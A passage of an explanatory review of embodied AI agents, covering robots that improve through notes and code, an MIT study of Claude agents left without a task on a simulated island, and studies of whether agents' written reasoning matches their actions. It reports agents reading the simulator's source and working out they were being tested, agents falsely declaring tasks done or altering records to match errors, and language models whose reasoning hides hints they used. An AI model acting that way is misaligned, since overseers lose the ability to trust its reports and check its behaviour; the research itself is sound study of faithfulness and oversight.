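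In the first bread trial, the model detected after 333 seconds that the tips of the tongs were out of view, and it turned the tool to get a better view. The system stored a lesson to check the tips. In the next two trials, the robot moved its free wrist camera to view them after 88 and 83 seconds.

Other systems improve programs instead of notes. In *ReSkill* (2026), repeated revisions raised average success on ten manipulation tasks from 30.0% to 86.2%, though on the same layouts used for development. Some tasks needed three to seven versions, but others needed as many as 69. Le Fil Robotique's *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) reports that coding agents with stored memories and skills reached 91.1% on eight real tasks. Revision can also get stuck. In one series of unsuccessful rounds from the 123-round log in *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026), the robot kept looking in the wrong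 place or failing to find the object.

Simulated tests support the same conclusion. According to 机器之心's *具身智能开始卷系统了* (2026), a Chinese news article, RoboFoundry raised GPT-5.5's average success on EmbodiedBench, a set of simulated tasks, from 56.9% to 72.7% by changing only the software around the model. Because the tasks were simulated, this doesn't show that RoboFoundry can cope with slow trials, wear or damage. In *RoboARCade* (2026), another simulated benchmark, autonomous improvement raised the number of successful trials from 19 of 50 to as many as 32. The agent still wrongly declared the task done at least 12 times, as often as before, so the gains came from reducing other kinds of failure.

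Notes and programs seem better when a robot can make only a few attempts, but a method like LEXP has to call a large model before every movement. For fast or delicate work that a robot will repeat thousands of times, training a smaller policy is probably worth the extra practice.

### What people still decided

The studies automated different parts of the process, so a robot that looks autonomous in one respect may depend on people in another.

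| Study | Tasks | Resetting the scene | Success check | When practice or a trial ended | What the system decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | People chose the kind of task and the form of the instructions | One person looked after several robots | Learned from human demonstrations | After about 20 hours for blocks and 8 for the banana | How to move, and whether it had succeeded |
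| Fang and colleagues | People wrote a list of eight | Mostly unnecessary, with 30 rescues in six hours | A vision-language model during practice, people for the final result | After six hours in the run described | Which possible task to practise next |
| Chen and colleagues | People chose seven and demonstrated each 25 times | People | People | After two rounds of 20 attempts | Which corrections to learn from |
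| Xiao and colleagues | People set each one | Code that people had helped to develop | Code based on people's examples, then fixed | After 50 successes in a row, for pin insertion | The training method and what to test next |
| Zeng and colleagues | People chose 12 | People prepared the starting positions | People | After 100 decisions, or when the model declared it had finished | The subgoals, the actions and which lessons to keep |

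None of these studies let a robot choose its own goals. FIND chose what to practice, but only from a list. ENPIRE's agents had much more freedom, since they could invent a training method nobody had suggested, but people set the target. Even research on exploration usually starts with an instruction. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), a coding agent explores and builds a collection of programs, but it starts with a person's instruction and a limited number of episodes.

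Parts of two studies went a little further. Before DGAC's main training, a vision-language model proposed simple interactions, such as closing a drawer, and the robot made about 400 attempts at them in three hours to teach the dynamics and value models how its actions turn out. Ghasemipour and colleagues also trained a model to look at the board and write an instruction, then gradually replaced their own instructions with the model's until it supplied all of them. They saw success improve on every kind of task, but they left the result out of their main findings because some operators had set up the robots incorrectly and there was no time to repeat the experiment.

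In both cases the system set its own exercises, but people had decided the purpose of the practice. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a survey, finds that people also still decide when a robot's weights should change and whether an apparent improvement is real. FIND updates its policy during practice without human approval, but it too relied on people to confirm that the robot had improved.

Fang and colleagues used a short, fixed list of tasks so that the robot's model could handle every instruction. A system that invented tasks freely would sometimes propose ones the robot can't do, and on a physical robot each failed attempt takes time and may break something. Researchers will probably widen the range of tasks gradually, as robots become better at recognising which ones are possible and safe.

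## What do agents do when nobody gives them a task?

The robots that practised in laboratories did so for purposes people had chosen. In October 2026, six researchers at MIT, led by Nathan Cloos and Antonio Norelli, reported an experiment in which they gave an AI agent a body on a simulated island and left it there for thirty hours without a task. According to *Is this machine playing?*, thirteen such agents climbed hills, drew pictures with blocks and made up their own sports. Afterwards they did better than agents new to the island on three of the four tasks the researchers gave them.

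### Thirty hours on an island

The researchers call the agent Eko. It is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running Claude Opus 4.7. It perceives the island as a text list of every object's position, size and colour, and it has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has flat-topped hills, twelve small cubes, a rock and a ring. Its highest point, the Spire, is too high to reach by jumping from the platform below it. A rock thrown hard enough produces new cubes when it lands, a rule the researchers hid for the agents to find.

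All thirteen agents started with the same island and the same files. Software then ran each of them in a cycle:

1. It opened a session with the word "Begin".
2. Whenever the agent stopped, it sent the message "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."
3. Five minutes before the end of the hour, it told the agent to update its memory files.
4. On the hour, it cleared the conversation, put every object back in its original place and started again.

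Only the agent's folder survived a reset. It contained a log of events, a file for knowledge and techniques, and any programs the agent had written. The researchers added the resets because agents in longer sessions became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops.

The researchers also had to isolate each agent, because in early runs agents read the island's source code and found other runs. Some worked out from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and wrote notes about what it might be testing. An agent that knows people are hoping for interesting behaviour may well produce some, so the main runs would be much less informative without this isolation.

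### What the agents did

Agent 9 tried to climb the Spire in its first hour and failed. In the second hour it found that it could use the rock as a step, stacked cubes on it and got to the top. It then discovered that throwing the rock made more cubes, and used 31 of them to spell its name. In the fifth hour it threw the ring into the sea and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. After a reset brought the ring back, the agent used it as a basketball hoop. Later it bowled the rock at ten cubes. It spent most of the second half of the run laying out patterns on the ground, including Orion and Cassiopeia.

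The other agents started from the same point but soon diverged. Eight of the thirteen reached the Spire, one of them only in the last hour. Agent 12 never climbed anything. It drew a new figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions, checking its list of earlier ones to avoid repeats, and wrote a program to lay out a Christmas tree. Agent 1 put eight cubes in a circle and challenged itself to hop all the way round without touching the ground. *Researchers Stranded an AI Agent on a Virtual Island* (Wright, 2026) describes how agent 2 lost the ring, the rock and a cube to the sea. It built a memorial from four blocks, walked to each compass point, and stood in the centre for the rest of the session.

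Agents also spent time doing nothing. After building a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, then answered one automatic message after another with just a full stop.

The researchers' favourite example is agent 10's juggling. The agent had written a program to throw two blocks up and catch them in turn, and it built a monument after ten apparently perfect cycles. It then tried fifty cycles, and the program reported fifty successes in 2.4 seconds. A single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to rise and fall, so the agent noticed the error. The program had been grabbing most of the blocks again within about a tenth of a second of releasing them. The agent withdrew the record in its log and made the program wait. It failed once because the wait was too short, then managed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds.

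### What thirty hours taught them

To test whether the agents had learned anything, the researchers gave each agent four goals, with an hour and a fresh island per goal. Thirteen new agents, identical except that their memory files were empty, attempted the same goals.

| Goal | Agents with 30 hours on the island | Newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two, and the best built 6 |
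| Get as many objects as possible onto the Spire | 10.3 on average | 3.5 on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | Similar scores, but two agents managed only four blocks | Similar scores, and every agent beat four blocks |

Twelve cubes make only two five-block towers, so an agent that built more must have known or discovered the trick with the rock. If experience made no difference, a gap as large as 8 against 2 would occur by chance about 4% of the time. For a small experiment, that is fairly good evidence that experience did make a difference, and the results for the Spire support this too.

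The comparison shows that time on the island helped the agents, but not whether choosing their own activities helped, because no agent spent thirty hours there under instructions. An agent told to find out everything it could about how objects move might have learned more than one that spent 25 sessions drawing.

The model's weights never changed, so whatever the agents had learned must have been in their files. The researchers tested this by deleting every mention of one technique or belief from an agent's files, then comparing the edited agent with an intact copy over five one-hour runs of each goal:

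- Without the rock trick, agent 2 went from six towers to two. Its scores on the other three goals didn't change.
- Agent 1 had learned to jump before throwing. Without that technique it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire instead of one minute. But it got *more* objects onto the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.
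- Agent 7 believed that placed blocks wouldn't stack reliably and that it had to throw them into position. This was false, and deleting it significantly raised the agent's tallest tower.

The researchers selected these three agents, and repeating a test five times on one agent's notes is not the same as testing five agents. Still, the effects are large and specific. Two of the three deletions improved something. A note about a clever technique can hurt an agent by leading it to use the technique where a more ordinary one works better.

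### Mistakes that protect themselves

Agent 12 failed to climb because of a note it had written to itself. In it, the agent recorded as "verified" that a jump lifted it about two centimetres, and advised its future self not to waste time trying to get onto the hills. Agent 9 measured jumps of more than six metres on the same island.

The instructions in the memory file should have prevented this. They required agents to separate what they had verified from what they suspected and to rewrite any belief that turned out to be false. But agent 12 never found out that its belief was false, because the advice attached to it kept the agent from making the attempt that would have refuted it. The agent read the note at the start of every session and never got onto a raised platform in thirty hours or in the tests afterwards.

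A person could have fixed the file in a few seconds. For cases where no person is available, the researchers suggest letting several agents share what they know, since different agents recorded different errors. The Minecraft team is an encouraging precedent because one of its agents caught another's false report.

### A rule the designers didn't know about

Six of the thirteen agents discovered that a block thrown during a jump goes much higher than one thrown from a standing position. The researchers hadn't known their simulator allowed this.

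In its sixth hour, Agent 1 expected a block thrown in mid-jump to reach a height of about 26, but the block reached 32. The agent guessed that the block was picking up some of the agent's upward speed, and tested this by throwing a block while falling from the top of a jump. A falling agent is still higher off the ground than a standing one, so the block should go higher than in a standing throw if only the height of release matters. But if the block picks up the agent's speed, the downward motion should reduce the height it reaches. The block reached 16.27, compared with 19.55 for an earlier standing throw, which supported the agent's guess.

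The island's code gives a thrown object the velocity

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35b

where s is the requested speed (at most 10), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up and b is the velocity of the agent's body. The agent had the mechanism right, though it never measured the 0.35. Agent 9, which also found the effect, recorded that blocks inherit the body's velocity in full.

The researchers described the island in general terms to Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, which added the last term when it wrote the code. Claude therefore discovered a rule that another AI system had put there. The idea is ordinary physics, and Opus 4.7 had surely read about it many times, but the agent still had to find out whether it applied on this island.

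The researchers picked this episode to illustrate good reasoning, but agents reasoned less well in other episodes. One agent concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was aerodynamic, but the island doesn't simulate air, and the throws weren't comparable.

### Where did the goals come from?

Cloos told Wright that the team wanted as few constraints as possible, but the agents had quite a lot of guidance about who they were. Their system prompt began "You are a being living in your world" and instructed them to adopt the persona in a file called SOUL.md. That file includes the lines "You are naturally curious. You get bored easily," and describes the agent as loving to explore and learn. The agents may have explored because they were more or less told to.

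To test this suspicion, the researchers ran five more agents, described in an appendix, without SOUL.md and with a system prompt that gave only the location of the agent's folder and how to connect to the island. They saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, but some hints remained. The five agents kept the memory files, which have headers for techniques, mistakes and hypotheses, and having a place to record what it learns gives an agent some reason to learn something. They also received the same messages urging them to keep doing whatever they wanted. The comparison was based on which activities appeared in the agents' notes, so it could have missed a change in how the agents did them.

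Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 did far less, even though they had the full instructions, including SOUL.md. Only one GPT-5.5 agent recorded building a tower, no Kimi agent recorded drawing a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten agents recorded reaching the Spire. A language model that searched all the transcripts for playful episodes found about 38 per run for Opus 4.7, 22 for Kimi and 15 for GPT-5.5. It counted any new goal an agent set itself, so these figures are more useful for comparing models than for measuring play. Each model ran inside its own company's coding assistant, which could explain part of the difference.

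One of the GPT-5.5 agents decided that the island needed a marker block at each compass point. Every reset moved the blocks to the middle, so the agent put all four back at the start of each of 29 consecutive sessions, walking about 400 metres each time. It also wrote programs to check the markers' positions, although nothing else on the island used the markers. When a block settled slightly off target, the agent often changed its records to match and aimed for the new position in the next session. As a result, the markers moved gradually outwards until one fell into the sea.

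Nobody asked for this, or for Claude's constellations. But it looks much like the work of a coding assistant, which spends much of its time writing tests and keeping records consistent with the facts. When Nachkov and colleagues left a language-model agent without a task, it similarly fell back on familiar material, writing calculators and password generators.

An agent's implementation and prompt always limit the goals it can choose, so Nachkov and colleagues aim only for behaviour that *appears* unlimited. Their agent, built on the small model Qwen3-4B, fell well short of that. When a person suggested something more novel, the next task it chose was better, but it didn't save the suggestion and soon lost it.

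They are surely right that the limits exist, but people's goals also depend on their genes, upbringing and surroundings. If having causes disqualified a goal, nobody would have goals of their own. It seems more informative to ask which changes to an agent would change its goals. The Qwen agent's goals varied a great deal with the wording of its prompt. Removing Eko's persona changed little, while replacing Claude with another model changed nearly everything. So Eko's goals seem to come mainly from the model's training and from the island, where the designers had provided blocks to stack and a summit just out of reach.

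Whether this makes the goals the agent's own depends on what we count as the agent. If the agent includes the trained model, a taste for building towers belongs to it in roughly the way a taste acquired in childhood belongs to an adult. However, a company can choose the tastes of its next model more precisely than any parent can choose a child's.

### Four things "autonomy" could mean

Calling such agents autonomous may mean that nobody supervises them, that they choose how to pursue their goals, that they choose the goals, or that they endorse the goals they have. The island provides good evidence on some of these claims but almost none on others.

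No person intervened during any of the runs, but the agents relied heavily on software to keep them going. The model frequently ended its turn as if it had finished, and only the automatic message restarted it. According to an MIT Technology Review article, carried in Chinese as RFID世界网's *AI独处30小时会自创游戏* (2026), the agents often just stood there until the message arrived. The Minecraft team had instructions to kill a dragon throughout its 27 hours, and a distant goal like this may keep an agent going as the hourly resets and reminders did on the island. The researchers want to limit this kind of independence and let agents play only in safe worlds where people can record what they do.

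The evidence is strongest that agents can work out how to reach a goal. Once an agent had decided to reach the Spire, it worked out a route, invented a ladder made from a rock and some blocks, and wrote programs to help. Agents also do this when people set their goals, so the behaviour seen on the island adds little new evidence on this point.

The experiment goes beyond earlier ones in how the agents chose their goals. No person specified the constellations, the hopping challenge or the juggling record, so all three were self-set. Unlike Voyager, Eko had no component that proposed the next task, and unlike Nachkov and colleagues' agent, it had no step in its loop that required one. The choice was still narrower than it looks, because nearly all the goals involved a few objects that someone had put there for the purpose, and several agents arrived at the same goals.

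An agent can have goals without endorsing them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people, unlike simpler creatures, can want to have some of their desires and wish to be rid of others. An addict may want a drug but also want not to be moved by that desire, in which case there is a clear sense in which the craving isn't the addict's own. To endorse a goal in this way, an agent would need some representation of itself and its goals, and an attitude towards those goals that affects what it does.

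Agent 10's juggling is the closest example of this on the island. The agent celebrated a result, then rejected it for not meeting the standard it was aiming for. But it was judging an attempt, and it never asked whether juggling was worth doing. The set-up also ruled out the most obvious test, which is to let agents rewrite the description of their own character, because SOUL.md ended with an instruction not to modify it. In such a test, the researchers could have told half the agents that they were curious and the other half that they liked to sit still. If both groups had edited their files in the same direction and then acted on the changes, that would have been some evidence of a preference about what sort of agent to be.

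The Qwen agent couldn't have taken such a test. When asked about "the agent", it could find and read the file containing its own prompt template, but it failed questions about itself and apparently never connected the source code in its folder with itself. It was a very small model, so we can infer little about Opus 4.7 from its failure.

### Is it play?

Biologists identify play by how an animal behaves, since they can't ask it whether it is having fun. *Is this machine playing?* takes the same approach with AI agents, using four signs from the literature on play: making up unnecessary rules, such as hopping around a circle instead of walking; returning to an activity in varied forms; pretending that one thing is another, such as using a ring as a hoop; and pursuing goals for the sake of the activity. Claude models of three sizes showed all four signs. Over ten hours, the largest, Opus 4.7,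 scored about five times as high on each sign as the smallest, Haiku 4.5.

The researchers used criteria for animal play from Gordon Burghardt, a psychologist at the University of Tennessee. He agrees that the behaviour meets some of them, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Another of his criteria is that animals play when they are safe, healthy and well fed. It is hard to say how this applies to an agent that has no hunger and is revived whenever it walks off the edge of the world.

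The main doubt is whether the agents were really playing. Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was impressed by the study but thinks it can't answer this. In remarks reproduced in Slashdot's *Left Alone With Nothing To Do, AI Agents Started Playing* (2026), she says the models might just be trying to follow the prompt and imitate humans. Language models learn to continue text, and when a text describes a curious being waking up on an island with some blocks, a likely continuation is that it explores, builds things and names them. The details fit this account well, since hearts as memorials and constellations such as Cassiopeia come from human culture and nothing on the island suggested them.

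In the article that RFID世界网 carries, Cloos concedes that it could all be role play, but replies that the agents weren't merely imagining play, because the play helped them learn. This is a good answer to the claim that the agents only told stories about themselves, but it doesn't help much against Yiu's point. A model playing a curious castaway still throws the rock and writes down what happens, so it would learn just as much as one that was curious in some deeper sense.

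The results from runs with other prompts and other models fit a trained character much better than a prompted one. If the prompt had created the playful character, removing SOUL.md should have made Claude duller, and giving SOUL.md to GPT-5.5 should have made that model livelier. Neither seems to have happened. Phillip Isola, one of the researchers, similarly describes Eko as an artefact that learned from human culture, was trained by Anthropic's engineers, and was then put on an island.

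It therefore seems fair to call the behaviour play in the sense biologists use for animals, but whether it involves anything like wanting to play remains open. The automatic message is the biggest obstacle to saying more. Animals spend energy on play and sometimes risk injury, which is partly why we think they want to play. Eko gave up nothing by playing, and whenever it stopped, the software prompted it to continue. The researchers could learn a lot by changing that message, for instance to an offer to end the session, and counting how many agents went back to their blocks.

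## Do an agent's explanations of its plans match what it does?

Much of what researchers know about the agents on the island comes from the agents' own notes. When agent 9 built a heart out of cubes, for example, the only evidence that it was a memorial was the agent's text. SIMA 2 and many robots also describe what they are doing and why, so users need to know how far to trust those descriptions.

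It matters when the agent writes an explanation. Suppose a user tells it to go to the house "coloured like a ripe tomato":

| When the agent writes it | Example | Could it have caused the walk to the house? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before acting, as a plan | "I'll find the red house, then walk to its door" | Yes, if the agent reads the plan as it acts |
| While acting, as reasoning | "The red house is on the right, so I'll turn right" | Yes, for the movements that follow |
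| Afterwards, as an account | "I chose this house because it is red" | No |

An explanation is *plausible* if it makes sense to a reader, and *faithful* if it reports what produced the behaviour. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* that reasoning can improve an agent's performance without reflecting how the agent chose its action.

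### How SIMA 2 learned to explain itself

SIMA 2 learned to write reasoning and dialogue from text that Gemini Pro added to recordings of human gameplay. The SIMA Team calls these annotated recordings "bridge" data because they connect language to action. The examples included correcting a mistake, following several instructions in a row, and standing still once the task was done.

Gemini Pro wrote the text after the player had acted, so the text can't have influenced what the player did. Suppose the player walked to the red house because it was the nearest. Given an instruction about a tomato and a recording of the player walking to a red house, Gemini Pro would probably write that the player chose the house for its colour. That explanation would be false even though it was consistent with the recording.

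Training on these examples doesn't force the agent to use its reasoning either. If o is what the agent sees, g the instruction, z the written reasoning and a the action, training raises

log π(z | o, g) + log π(a | o, g, z)

The first term trains the agent to write what Gemini Pro wrote. The second trains it to press the keys the player pressed, using any combination of the image, the instruction and the reasoning z that works. If the image and the instruction are enough to predict the key press, the network does not need to use z.

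But when the agent plays, it writes its reasoning first, and its next key presses can depend on that text. An explanation that first described someone else's behaviour can then influence what the agent does. This seems most likely when the text makes the action easier to work out, as when the instruction mentions a tomato and the agent writes "the red house on the right".

The reinforcement learning that followed could strengthen this link, because the agent is rewarded when its reasoning leads it to the right house. It wouldn't correct reasoning that was false but harmless, since the reward mainly depended on finishing the task or answering a question correctly. Foutter and colleagues saw something similar when they compared Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning on 200 scenes. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning was no better,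 or worse.

### Testing the tomato explanation

Researchers can test whether reasoning causes an action by changing the reasoning and leaving everything else alone. For the tomato instruction, they could pause SIMA 2 after it writes "the red house on the right", replace this with "the blue house on the left", and let it continue. Suppose they ran each version 20 times, with these invented results:

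| Reasoning the agent reads | Walks to the red house | Walks to the blue house | Gets lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Its own | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Its own, reworded | 18 | 0 | 2 |
| Edited to name the blue house | 5 | 13 | 2 |
| None | 9 | 4 | 7 |

The edit sends the agent to the wrong house in 13 runs, so the text strongly affects its choice. The reworded control shows that the agent responds to the meaning of the text and not just to any change in the wording. In five runs the agent goes to the red house anyway, so the instruction and the image also affect its choice directly.

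In the last row, researchers remove the reasoning and the agent succeeds half as often, so it needs the text for this instruction. It might not need the text for "go to the red house", where the instruction already names the colour. A removal test can also mislead. An agent that has always had text to read may do badly without it only because the blank is unfamiliar.

Neither test would reveal a cause that the agent leaves out of its explanation. Suppose the games SIMA 2 trained on often had a marker above the player's destination. Researchers could put a marker above the blue house and see where the agent goes. If it walks to the blue house and says it is following the marker, it has misunderstood the instruction but explained itself faithfully. If it walks there and mentions only tomatoes and colours, its explanation is unfaithful.

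Foutter and colleagues use a stricter definition of faithfulness, in which the scene can affect the action only through the reasoning. Overwriting "keep lane" with "turn right" must therefore always produce a right turn. No agent that steers by sight could fully meet this standard. SIMA 2, for example, has to look at the street to walk down it. A more practical test is whether the stated reason affects the action in the way it is supposed to.

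### Two tests of the same robot model

DeepThinkVLA is a vision-language-action model that writes a short passage of reasoning before every ten movements of a robot arm. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, tested it in simulation on ten tasks, such as turning on a stove. All ten tasks use the same scene, so the arm can't tell from the image which one to do. The researchers renamed the objects in the instruction, the reasoning or both, and ran 600 attempts in each condition:

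| Instruction | Reasoning | Success at the original task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | The model's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | Objects renamed | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | The model's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects renamed | Correct | 59.3% |

When the arm was given the wrong instruction, correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points and helped on all ten tasks. The reasoning text therefore steers the arm, but not completely. The researchers had predicted that correct reasoning would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points below. The wrong instruction probably still affected the arm directly, and the conflict between the two texts may also have reduced success.

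Seven months later, *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the reasoning of a version of the same model had almost no effect on how often it succeeded. Over 100 simulated attempts, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish instead, and 91% with no reasoning. When the researchers reversed one type of claim in the reasoning, such as whether the arm was holding something, it succeeded 87% to 91% of the time. These edits did change some of the gripper's commands, but not in the direction the new text called for.

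They also checked whether the gripper did what the model had just written. When the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved that way during the next ten steps in only 9.0% of cases. They moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. Some of the cases with little movement may not be mismatches, since the fingers don't need to close while the arm is still reaching for a cup. It is harder to explain why the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened when the model had written that it would release an object.

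These results may conflict less than they seem to. Karnik and colleagues always gave the arm a correct instruction, so it could do the task without using its reasoning. Trinh and colleagues found their largest effect when the reasoning was the only text that named the right goal. In three other sets of tasks, where the scene or the instruction made the goal clearer, renaming objects in the reasoning lowered scores by only 3 to 6 points. A test with 100 attempts could easily miss an effect that small.

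Less formal evidence is mixed. *OneTwoVLA* (2025) reports that a robot of the same name reached towards the wrong place when its reasoning gave the wrong location for some food. But nobody had edited the reasoning to test whether it affected the movement, so misperceiving the scene may have caused both errors.

### Can a robot do without its reasoning?

In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies on written reasoning but left it out of some examples, so the policies learned to act with or without it. On a standard set of 90 simulated tasks, these policies succeeded about 90% of the time without writing any reasoning, about the same as policies that always wrote it. On a real robot, writing the reasoning still worked best, though it made the robot about three times slower.

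The researchers conclude that learning to write the reasoning improves the network's internal representation of the scene. For example, a policy that has learned to write where the carrot is may keep track of the carrot even when it writes nothing. Giving a policy meaningless extra text didn't help, so the benefit doesn't seem to come just from more computation. Writing out reasoning can therefore be very useful in training but have little effect on what the robot does later.

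Some driving models seem to depend even less on their reasoning. *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports that removing the reasoning changed a model's planning only slightly, while removing information about the route and the car's own motion made the planning much worse. The paper proposes that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and not a step towards the plan.

### When words and actions agree for the wrong reason

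Self-driving cars have had the most thorough tests. In these models, it turns out that reasoning can match the car's behaviour without causing it, and can also cause behaviour that it doesn't match:

| Model | Does the car do what the text says? | Does changing the text's meaning change the path? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ORION | Usually, with 74% to 100% agreement on speed | Hardly, since shuffled words have the same effect |
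| AutoVLA | Usually, in 187 of 202 moves to the left or right | Slightly |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not, with agreement in 71 of 155 moves to the left or right | Yes |

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) took a passage of ORION's reasoning that reduced the distance the car planned to travel and put it into every step of a drive. On average, the planned distance over three seconds fell by 0.437 metres. It fell by 0.429 metres with the same words in random order, and by 0.846 metres with the single word "depicts" repeated. ORION's text and its driving probably agree because both depend on what the cameras show.

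Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of reasoning text that researchers inserted. On an empty simulated road, inserted text about a stopped car made it travel 20.1 metres less in 5.9 seconds. The researchers then put a pedestrian near the kerb and inserted text saying that the road was clear. The car hit the pedestrian in all four trials, though it had always stopped when Alpamayo wrote its own reasoning. The false text had no effect when a stopped car blocked the lane, presumably because the obstacle was too obvious. The researchers treat these effect sizes as upper limits because the simulator looked unlike the real footage Alpamayo had trained on, which may have made it rely on text more than usual.

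Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested Alpamayo 1.5 on recordings of real driving. They reversed or replaced the decision in its reasoning and measured how much its path changed, subtracting the change caused by a harmless rewording. The largest remaining change was about a fifth of that caused by blanking the cameras. For AutoVLA and ORION, deleting the text or replacing it with filler changed the path far more than changing its meaning did, which is the problem with removal tests described above.

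Alpamayo's poor record on left and right comes from the same study. The median endpoint of the paths it planned after writing "left" was only a centimetre from the median endpoint after writing "right". The test may be a little unfair, because many of these moves are small nudges within a lane, which a bend in the road could hide. But AutoVLA passed a similar test on the same recordings, with agreement in 66 of 74 cases.

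Nguyen and colleagues describe a trade-off between faithfulness and safety in self-driving cars. If a car's reasoning controls its driving, a false sentence in that reasoning can cause a crash. If it doesn't, errors in the reasoning are less dangerous, but passengers can learn less from it about why the car braked.

### Causes that the explanation leaves out

There is little evidence on whether embodied agents mention everything that influences them. The closest test is another by Manalu and colleagues, who took objects that a driving model had named in its reasoning, such as a parked truck, and erased them from the camera images. The new reasoning never mentioned the missing object, so the text depends on what the cameras show. But the new path didn't always match the new reasoning. The test also covered only causes that the model had named, so it couldn't reveal any that the model had left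 out.

Researchers have studied omitted causes more directly in language models, which are not embodied agents. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues shifted models' answers by up to 36% with cues that the written reasoning didn't mention. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Both models are now old, and a hint in an exam question is very different from a marker above a house. But SIMA 2 was also made by further training a language model, so it could easily have the same weakness.

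Language models can also give unfaithful accounts of what they have just done. Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One part of the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition from people's explanations, much as SIMA 2 learned to explain its play from explanations generated by Gemini Pro.

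*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared driving models' answers to causal questions with the paths they planned. It asked, for example, whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red, and had each model plan a path for the changed situation. Across 13 models, accuracy on the questions had no measurable relation to planning accuracy. One model, ORION, answered 57% of the questions correctly but planned essentially the same path in 98.7% of the changed situations. A model can therefore answer correctly about what would make it stop and still not plan to stop when that happens.

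### Training the explanation to match

Foutter and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by training a critic, Pinocchio, to check whether a driving model's description fits the scene, its justification follows from the description, its chosen manoeuvre follows from the justification, and its path matches both. They then rewarded the model for passing these checks as well as for planning accurate paths. On German roads, which the model hadn't trained on, the share of outputs that passed every check rose from 27.7% to 61.4%. Training for accurate paths alone raised the share to 43.4%.

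The researchers say that passing the checks doesn't prove faithfulness. A model could choose its path in some other way and still write a justification consistent with it, as ORION seems to do with its speed. So they also added hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to images of 66 scenes. The retrained model responded properly in both its reasoning and its path in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both models did very badly, and the difference of about two scenes is too small to tell us much.

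Rewarding agreement may also make an agent's reasoning worse. Alpamayo's developers rewarded it for matching its path to its reasoning, and it correctly answered only 36.9% of the questions about causes in *CausalDriveBench*, compared with 70.6% for a general model from the family it was built on. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the reward discouraged unusual but correct reasoning. This is a guess, because they compared only three models, all trained in different ways.

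### What imperfect explanations are good for

A plan can reveal a misunderstood instruction before the agent acts on it. If SIMA 2 replied to the tomato instruction by writing that it would look for a vegetable garden, the user could correct it straight away. This works even if the plan doesn't cause the agent's movements, as long as the same misunderstanding affects both. AutoVLA's text is a good predictor of the car's direction, even though it has little influence on the car.

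Correcting an agent by editing its reasoning works only if the reasoning affects what the agent does. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier robot study in which people rewrote a policy's faulty reasoning and raised its success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Karnik and colleagues automated this correction with a second model that detects reasoning likely to go wrong and steers it towards more accurate reasoning. On 300 difficult drives, this method cut Alpamayo 1.5's collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7%. It also raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's claims about what the robot was holding from 69% to 90%, but the robot's success rate stayed at about 78%.

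Developers can also use a robot's written plans to find out which part of it is failing. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, found that their robot's plans were always correct on a set of familiar tasks, and that most failures came from movements that didn't carry out the plan. They had the robot generate several movements, simulated the results, and used a vision-language model to choose the movement whose result best matched the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. They call the match between plan and outcome "faithfulness", but their method only helps the robot carry out its plan and doesn't show why the robot wrote that plan.

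An agent's explanation may not mention everything that influenced it. If SIMA 2 writes about the colour of a house, its user can't rule out that a marker also influenced it. Researchers can get better evidence by changing a suspected cause and watching what happens, as the island researchers did when they deleted single notes from their agents' memory.

A good test result also applies only to the model and kind of task tested. DeepThinkVLA's reasoning mattered a lot in one set of tasks but hardly at all in others. An agent that retrains on its own attempts would need new tests as it changes, especially in a loop like SIMA 2's, where the judge scores the video of an attempt without checking whether the reasoning behind it was true.

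## How predictable is an agent that keeps learning?

Developers usually test an AI system and then release the version they tested. An agent that retrains on its own attempts, or adds to its notes every day, soon differs from that version. How well its past behaviour predicts its future behaviour depends on what we want to predict and on whether anyone keeps monitoring it.

### Novel and learnable

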